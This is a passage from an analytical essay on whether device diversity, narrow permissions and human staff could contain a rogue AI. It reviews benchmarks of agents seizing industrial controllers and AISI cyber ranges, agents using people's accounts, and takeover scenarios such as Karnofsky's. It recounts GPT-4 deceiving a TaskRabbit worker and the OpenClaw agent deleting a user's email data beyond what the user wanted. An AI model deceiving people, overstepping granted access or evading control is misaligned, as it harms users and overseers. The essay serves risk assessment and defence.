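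Agents obtained a reading in 118 of 120 runs on two makes of controller, but in only 24 of 120 on the other two. This supports the containment argument, since skill with one maker's equipment did not simply carry over to the next.

The difficulty depended heavily on the model, though. On the two difficult controllers, GPT 5.5 obtained a reading in 16 of 24 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 24, while the other three models failed in all 72 of their runs. Device differences that completely stopped some models were therefore only a partial obstacle to another model of the same generation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people should treat such differences as "eroding friction" and not rely on them as a lasting barrier.

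They also ran 60 attempts on a software controller that offered all four processes through one common interface. Every attempt changed something relevant, compared with 57% on the physical controllers, and half sustained the effect, compared with 31%. The physical controllers' mixed interfaces seem to have cut the final success rate by a little over a third. This is about the closest anyone has come to measuring how much device diversity hinders AI agents, but it is a rough measure because a software controller differs from a physical one in other ways.

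The results for the two harder controllers in PLCBench show that some devices are hard to learn, but they don't show that variety protects. A country that used only one of these two makes would have resisted the agents better than a country with an even mix of all four. Using a single make is risky because an agent that works it out once could use what it learned everywhere. PLCBench didn't test this risk, because each run started from scratch and so measured only how hard a controller is to handle the first time.

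### What the agents did not know about the process

In the 62 runs that failed later, the agent had changed something that mattered, but the control program counteracted the change or the process did not respond as the agent needed. On the two easier controllers, the four models other than GPT 5.5 succeeded in 15 of 24 runs with the single tank but only 3 of 24 with the four linked tanks. Since the controllers were the same, the difference came from the process.

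When Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs and gave the agents a fuller view of what the process was doing, the number of successes rose from 38 to 57. The improvement did not come from better access, since the agents had already connected to the controllers every time. So an AI can learn some of what Green, Krotofil and Abbasi thought an intruder would need to know about the process just by watching it, although PLCBench did not test whether the agents could avoid detection.

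For GPT 5.5, the strongest model, unfamiliar equipment was a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar processes. It failed in only 10 of its 48 runs, and in 8 of those it never obtained a reading. Once it had changed something relevant, it sustained the effect in 38 of 40 runs. These results are evidence against the view that the need for process knowledge is the more durable protection, which one might expect because makers can standardise their equipment but not the physics.

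The processes were probably too easy to answer the question. A simulated tank behaves the same way every time, and even four linked tanks are very simple compared with a heat plant. The results were reversed with the robot dog. Opus 4.7 connected easily, perhaps because the robot was well documented, but then failed at control, perhaps because a real beach ball is unpredictable.

GPT 5.5 produced 38 of the 75 successes, with at least one in every pairing. Without it, the average success rate falls from 31% across five models to 19% across four. GPT 5.5's own rate of 79% is more relevant to a rogue AI, since a system capable of escaping its developers' control would probably be more capable than average. But GPT 5.5 was not fully reliable, and succeeded in all three attempts in only 9 of the 16 pairings. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

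PLCBench left out most of what protects a real plant. Zhou and colleagues gave the agents a network connection to the controller, which an intruder would first have to obtain. No operators were watching, and the study did not test any defences or examine damage to equipment or effects on a whole plant. The 30-second target is also short compared with the hours that staff at a waterworks or heat plant may have to respond. The results show that AI can do much of the technical work on an unfamiliar controller, but not that it could keep a town's water off.

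The article *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test on physical equipment in an isolated laboratory belonging to the consultancy Booz Allen. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios on industrial systems that were new to them. They adapted when something blocked them and had equipment moving within minutes. Booz Allen sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Moving a machine once is also much easier than keeping a process in a desired state. Still, the test is evidence against the idea that agents can cope only with simulated equipment.

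### Cooling Tower

These tests started close to the machinery, but the UK's AISI has a longer test called Cooling Tower, which simulates a network where an attack on an industrial control system takes seven steps. Models released by early 2026 completed fewer than two steps on average.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, also failed at first. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. GPT-5.5 got stuck there too, according to The Decoder. These failures are almost no evidence of whether the industrial equipment was a barrier, because neither model got far enough to be tested on it.

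AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the same figures. AI can evidently get through the industrial part, but Cooling Tower simulates one site, so it doesn't measure how much extra work a second, different site would take.

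AISI also gave the models a foothold in the test network, which had no active defenders or defensive tools. The models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test lacked most of the kinds of people and equipment that limited the harm in Poland and Ukraine.

AISI's latest result, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), comes from a simulated company office network. It is not a follow-up to Cooling Tower, but it tests the sort of obstacle that had stopped earlier models there. The network has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both of these OpenAI models took it over in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

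Zero Energy ran automated security software, but no person or AI responded to incidents (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Similar software stopped the attack on the large Polish heat plant, so its failure to stop these models is worrying, though the two cases are only loosely comparable. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network was small and had no real users, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI has said it wants to build tests with active monitoring and real-time response, which would reveal much more about what happens when defenders respond to an attack.

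### How widely the expertise has spread

Models differ widely in this kind of skill. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a study by the security company Frenos in which three of ten models produced workable plans for attacks on industrial systems in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models did so in only 18% to 32%. The study tested only planning, and the models received information about the targets. Frenos, which sells its services to the operators of such systems, did not name the models, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

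A protection that stops most models is of limited use if the best models can get past it and the others soon catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the leading closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026 the open models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. They were also much cheaper to run than closed models of similar ability. AISI did not know whether open models would match the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

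In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The next two models beat that trend. AISI measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it, so task length is a fairly direct estimate of how much expert labour a model can replace. The estimate covers general cyber skills and has no separate figure for learning new devices.

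### The same help for defenders

Defenders of industrial systems also have to understand many kinds of equipment with too few specialists. One of their methods is to reconstruct a known attack on a model of a plant, which is the slow step, then see what their defences miss, improve them and run the attack again.

In summer 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used Claude Sonnet 4 to do this on a model water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the laboratory's estimate that the work took three hours instead of multiple weeks. If "multiple weeks" means at least two 40-hour weeks, the AI made the work at least about 27 times faster, which is within the range that Project Fetch found. This figure is less solid than Project Fetch's because the laboratory estimated how long people would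 take instead of timing them. Its researchers had also built special tools for Claude to use, though when one of them failed, Claude found another way.

Defenders have an advantage over most intruders, as the model plant illustrates. A water company has the plans of its own plant and staff who know how it behaves, and it can rehearse on a copy. An outsider may have to learn on the real plant, where mistakes could reveal the intrusion or do harm. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might disrupt a service. An AI that was still learning how an unfamiliar pump works could therefore stop it by accident. Device diversity doesn't prevent such accidents and may make them more likely.

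AI could also make it cheaper to maintain a diversity of systems. Aucsmith's main objection to running several systems was the cost of writing and supporting software for each, and language models can now do much of that work. The gain would be smaller if the same few models wrote every version, because AI agents that wrote the missile program separately often made the same mistakes.

### Who can use it faster?

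An intruder needs to find only one flaw that can still be exploited, but a defender who finds the same flaw has to get a fix onto every affected device. AI speeds up finding the flaw and writing the fix, but it does much less to speed up installing the fix, which depends on companies, owners and maintenance schedules.

The answer therefore varies a lot by device. Buterin expects developers to find bugs first, which is plausible for a new product from a company that will still be supporting it in five years. A vendor that can update all its devices remotely, as DJI did with the Romo, can also fix a newly discovered flaw within days. Such a company has plenty of time to act in the four to seven months before open models catch up.

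Sabin reports that many operators of essential services lack staff and money, and testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt a service that people depend on. With AI's help, a waterworks might learn about a flaw in an afternoon and then have to wait months for a safe moment to fix it. A household router or TV box whose maker has stopped supporting it will get no fix, however quickly somebody finds the flaw.

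AI helps defenders most where a vendor controls its devices centrally, and least where devices are scattered and nobody maintains them. Scattered, mismatched devices may well be harder to command all at once, but their flaws last longest, and the savings in expert labour go almost entirely to intruders. This complicates the containment argument that such devices are safer.

Some defences don't require new firmware. Zhou and colleagues suggest letting only approved machines connect to a controller's engineering services, and checking changes against the current state of the process before accepting them. They also recommend independent safety mechanisms where failure would be serious, like the float switch on the waterworks' pump. Because a fuller view of the process helped their agents so much, they suggest keeping detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change anything. They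 did not test any of these measures. None requires the controllers to differ from one another, and an operator could use several of them to protect old equipment that nobody will ever update.

In July 2026 the US Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER, announced Stormbreaker, a testbed developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to CESER (2026), Stormbreaker evaluates language models and AI agents in power systems and other industrial settings. Sabin lists recent efforts by the White House, AI companies and security organisations to give operators cheaper help. A small water company could use that help to find which of its machines are exposed, but it would still need somebody to disconnect them.

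## Would a rogue AI need to break into devices at all?

In most of the cases so far, intruders got into equipment whose owners wanted to keep them out. But owners also choose to give software access. A household that wants an assistant to manage the heating connects it to the thermostat, and an AI running that assistant can then turn the heating off without guessing a password or finding a security flaw. An AI could also ask a person to turn it off. This leads to the objection that differences between devices may slow an intruder down but are much less of an obstacle to an AI that has permission to use the devices or people to help it.

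### One assistant, many makes

Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, works with tens of thousands of devices and services, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026). Its newer version, Alexa+, runs on large language models. Amazon lists Philips Hue lights and Roborock vacuum cleaners among the products it can control. In January 2026, Amazon announced versions for some BMW cars, Samsung televisions and Bosch coffee machines.

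Amazon has sold more than 600 million devices, and 97% of those it has ever shipped can support Alexa+ (Gülen, *Amazon*, 2026). Sales figures include devices that people have since thrown away, and they do not measure how many owners connect anything to the assistant. A figure from Japan is a better guide to how much people use Alexa. Amazon told reporters there in October that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions in the country in a year (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026), or about seven million a day.

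Suppose somebody asks for a warmer bedroom. The assistant works out which device can do this, then uses software that Amazon or the device's maker has already written to turn the request into the command that make of heater expects. The AI giving the order doesn't have to deal with the differences between heaters.

The earlier formula for the work of learning n kinds of device, n × (s + w), shows how much this could save. At nine days of study and one day of waiting each, 40 makes of heating system take 400 days. If one interface covers them all, the study happens only once:

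work = s + n × w = 9 + 40 × 1 = 49 days

These numbers are only illustrative, but they fit the PLCBench results, in which AI agents did better through a common interface than on the physical controllers.

Matter, a smart-home standard that Amazon, Apple, Google and other companies launched in 2022, goes further by getting the devices themselves to accept the same commands, so the same instruction switches on a Matter plug from any maker. Later versions cover heat pumps, water heaters and car chargers, which use far more power than a light bulb. Many makers also build on the same free code, so a flaw in that code could affect many brands.

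But Matter strengthens one of the other protections. Its commands travel over the home network, so owners can still control their devices when the maker's cloud is down. Each new controller also needs the owner's permission before it can command any device. Matter therefore trades some device diversity for some local control, which may well be worthwhile for a household that worries about the maker's servers.

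A common interface often covers only a device's simplest functions. An assistant may be able to start a vacuum cleaner but not steer it, just as Kia's website could unlock a car but not apply the brakes. Permission in one home also gives no access to devices in other homes. To reach many homes this way, a rogue AI would have to be running the assistant in all of them, so its reach would depend more on how many households use the same assistant than on how many brands they own.

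### Agents that use people's accounts

Personal agents can do more than most voice assistants because they can use services made for people. Meta announced one called Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched its own, Dots, later that month. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, where it can open a browser, fill out forms and keep working after the user closes the app. Users can connect it to apps including those for email, payments, shopping and smart homes, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*. If an agent can use a website as a customer would, the device's maker does not need to build a special connection for it.

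More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, about one in 38, set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal figures in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. OpenAI at first offered Dots only to people paying $100 a month. On 2 December it opened them to $20 subscribers and to users in Europe, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). None of these figures measures how many people have connected an agent to a heater or a door lock.

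The permissions are fairly narrow, at least on paper. Muse's users choose which apps it can use, and can let it read their email but not send any. It asks before making a purchase and keeps a record of everything it has done. A separate system called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user, and a permission can cover a single transaction or a limited time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026), the Ukrainian edition of its release notes, describes a payment feature with a similar check, in which the user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with something like a face or fingerprint scan.

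Other arrangements restrict access less. All the Grok Bots on one user's account share a computer, including its signed-in websites and stored credentials, according to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*. A user who signs in to a heating company's website for one Bot has therefore signed in for all of them. OpenAI warned users of an earlier agent that the agent could change the settings of accounts they had signed it in to, and that the safeguards did not eliminate all risks.

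These permissions protect each user separately, and every Dot has its own cloud computer, which should make it harder for someone who hijacks one Dot to reach the rest. But at launch all Dots ran on the same model, GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI now sends some tasks to cheaper models of its own. If the model itself were pursuing its own ends, separate computers would offer much less protection, because each would be running the same rogue AI. Something like Sentinel could still block a harmful action, provided it did not share the fault that caused the action.

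### Robots that share a model

The same problem could arise in robots. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's technology into four layers. The sensors and motors are at the bottom, followed by the operating system, the software that plans and decides, and the cloud, where a fleet of robots may receive updates and connect to shared foundation models (large AI models that serve many purposes). Two robots can have different motors and operating systems but depend on the same model to decide what to do.

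Very different machines can inherit weaknesses from the language models they use. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing this in four-legged robots and driving assistants. As with Unitree's Wi-Fi flaw, the weakness is in a shared component, but here that component makes the decisions.

Robot makers may choose models from different companies, so it matters whether *similar* models also fail in the same way. Some of the best evidence comes from tests without robots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even if different companies had built them. The AI agents that repeated Knight and Leveson's missile experiment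 also tended to fail on the same inputs.

This evidence applies only indirectly to robots. A wrong answer in a test is not the same as a dangerous movement, and two robots that receive the same bad plan may carry it out differently because one has wheels and the other has legs. Shared mistakes also don't imply shared aims, so they are better evidence about accidents than about a rogue AI. Still, they give some reason to doubt that buying robots from several makers would keep most of them working properly when one kind failed.

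Shared models have had limited physical reach partly because good robots are scarce. Perlo and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies were only slowly pairing new robot models with hardware advanced enough to use them. Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands while a robot is moving. These would work whichever model gave the command, like the float switch at the waterworks.

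### Acting through people

A rogue AI with no access to any machine could still affect the physical world if people did things for it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) answer the objection that "AI has no body" by arguing that a body is only one way to influence the world, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They add that although experiments have shown language models using software tools under test conditions, this does not establish that the models could reliably operate critical infrastructure.

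Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, makes the same assumption about the powerful AI he expects. It would have no body of its own, but through a computer it could direct people, order materials and control existing robots and laboratory equipment. (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic.)

The best-known version of the argument comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely. Because developing such a system would take far more computing power than running it, he estimates that whoever developed the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies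 and operate robots remotely. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

Karnofsky assumes that these AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with one another, and leaves the question of why to later posts. He accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He also rejects the idea that AIs belonging to many companies and governments would keep one another in check. He argues that if they all cooperated, only their total number and resources would matter.

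This is as much a challenge to scattered ownership as to device diversity, and it depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs coordinate. Buterin's hope for local defence assumes the opposite, that the AIs helping to protect different cities are not all on the same side. The evidence on shared mistakes doesn't settle which assumption is right, since models can make the same errors without cooperating.

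A rogue AI might not need to break into devices if it could get the people who already know how to work them to follow its instructions. An engineer can close a valve of any make by hand, and probably understands the plant better than an AI that has never operated it. Staff on site limited the harm in Poland and Ukraine, but local control would offer no protection if the staff were following a rogue AI's instructions, knowingly or not.

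In a few recorded cases, all of them harmless, AI systems have gotten people to do things for them. In a safety test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers carried out some of the steps for the model, so the case is better evidence that the model could mislead someone than that it could hire someone unaided.

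A clearer case of an AI paying for physical work came in 2025, when Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude could have Andon's staff restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some items for less than they cost. In February 2026, RentAHuman opened as a website where AI agents could hire people for physical tasks. Early press reports described far more people offering to work than jobs available.

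The shop and the website show that an AI can arrange physical work. This isn't very surprising, since delivery apps have sent drivers to addresses for years. Neither was a test of whether people would keep helping an AI once its requests seemed suspicious.

### Can people take the access back?

A person who grants an AI access can also withdraw it, which is a clear advantage over a break-in. A Muse user can disconnect a service at any time, and Meta could presumably stop every Muse at once. Services can also refuse access. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking company, has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Nobody could cut off the Mirai botnet this way, because its devices belonged to thousands of owners, most of whom didn't know their devices were infected.

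Withdrawing access still requires somebody to notice the problem in time. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, wrote that an agent called OpenClaw deleted her data after she gave it access to her email. She said she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. She stopped it there, but had already lost some data. OpenClaw is also open-source, so no company can switch off every copy, although a company that supplies the underlying model could cut off its own customers.

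Organisations may find it harder than households do to stop using an AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. A family can go back to using the light switch, but a hospital that has reorganised its work around an AI may not have enough staff to operate without it.

But people can hand over a decision without losing control. Chin and colleagues argue that control exists at several levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A family that lets an assistant choose the temperature still controls its heating if someone can notice that the house is cold and turn up the thermostat.

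Narrow permissions help only if people keep them narrow. Meta's executives told Axios that users who have to approve every small action may start approving requests reflexively, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide in advance which tasks are low-risk. Sienicki and Sienicki add that operators may grant broad access for convenience and expand a system's role later. An agent's initial permissions are therefore weak evidence of what it will be able to do a year later.

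People may also refuse to help, as the maintainer in AISI's open-internet test did, or report what they have been asked to do. The chance that somebody speaks up rises quickly with the number of people involved. If each of n people independently has a probability p of reporting a request, then

chance that at least one reports it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 50 people each have an independent 5% chance of reporting the problem, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. That figure could be much lower if people don't realise anything is wrong, because each person's chance of reporting may then be close to zero. A report also has to reach somebody who takes it seriously.

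Slow adoption could also limit how much access people give AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will do more to determine the pace of AI's effects. If they are right, an AI able to run a waterworks might exist for years before many operators let one do so, giving them time to find out where it fails.

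Institutions may be just as slow to introduce safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki note that institutions can improve and still fall behind what AI systems can do. The consumer market is moving faster. The cost of running agents was one obstacle there, but Forlini reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. The argument that adoption will be slow is therefore stronger for power stations, which have safety procedures and regulators, than for homes, where one person can connect an agent to a heat pump in an evening.
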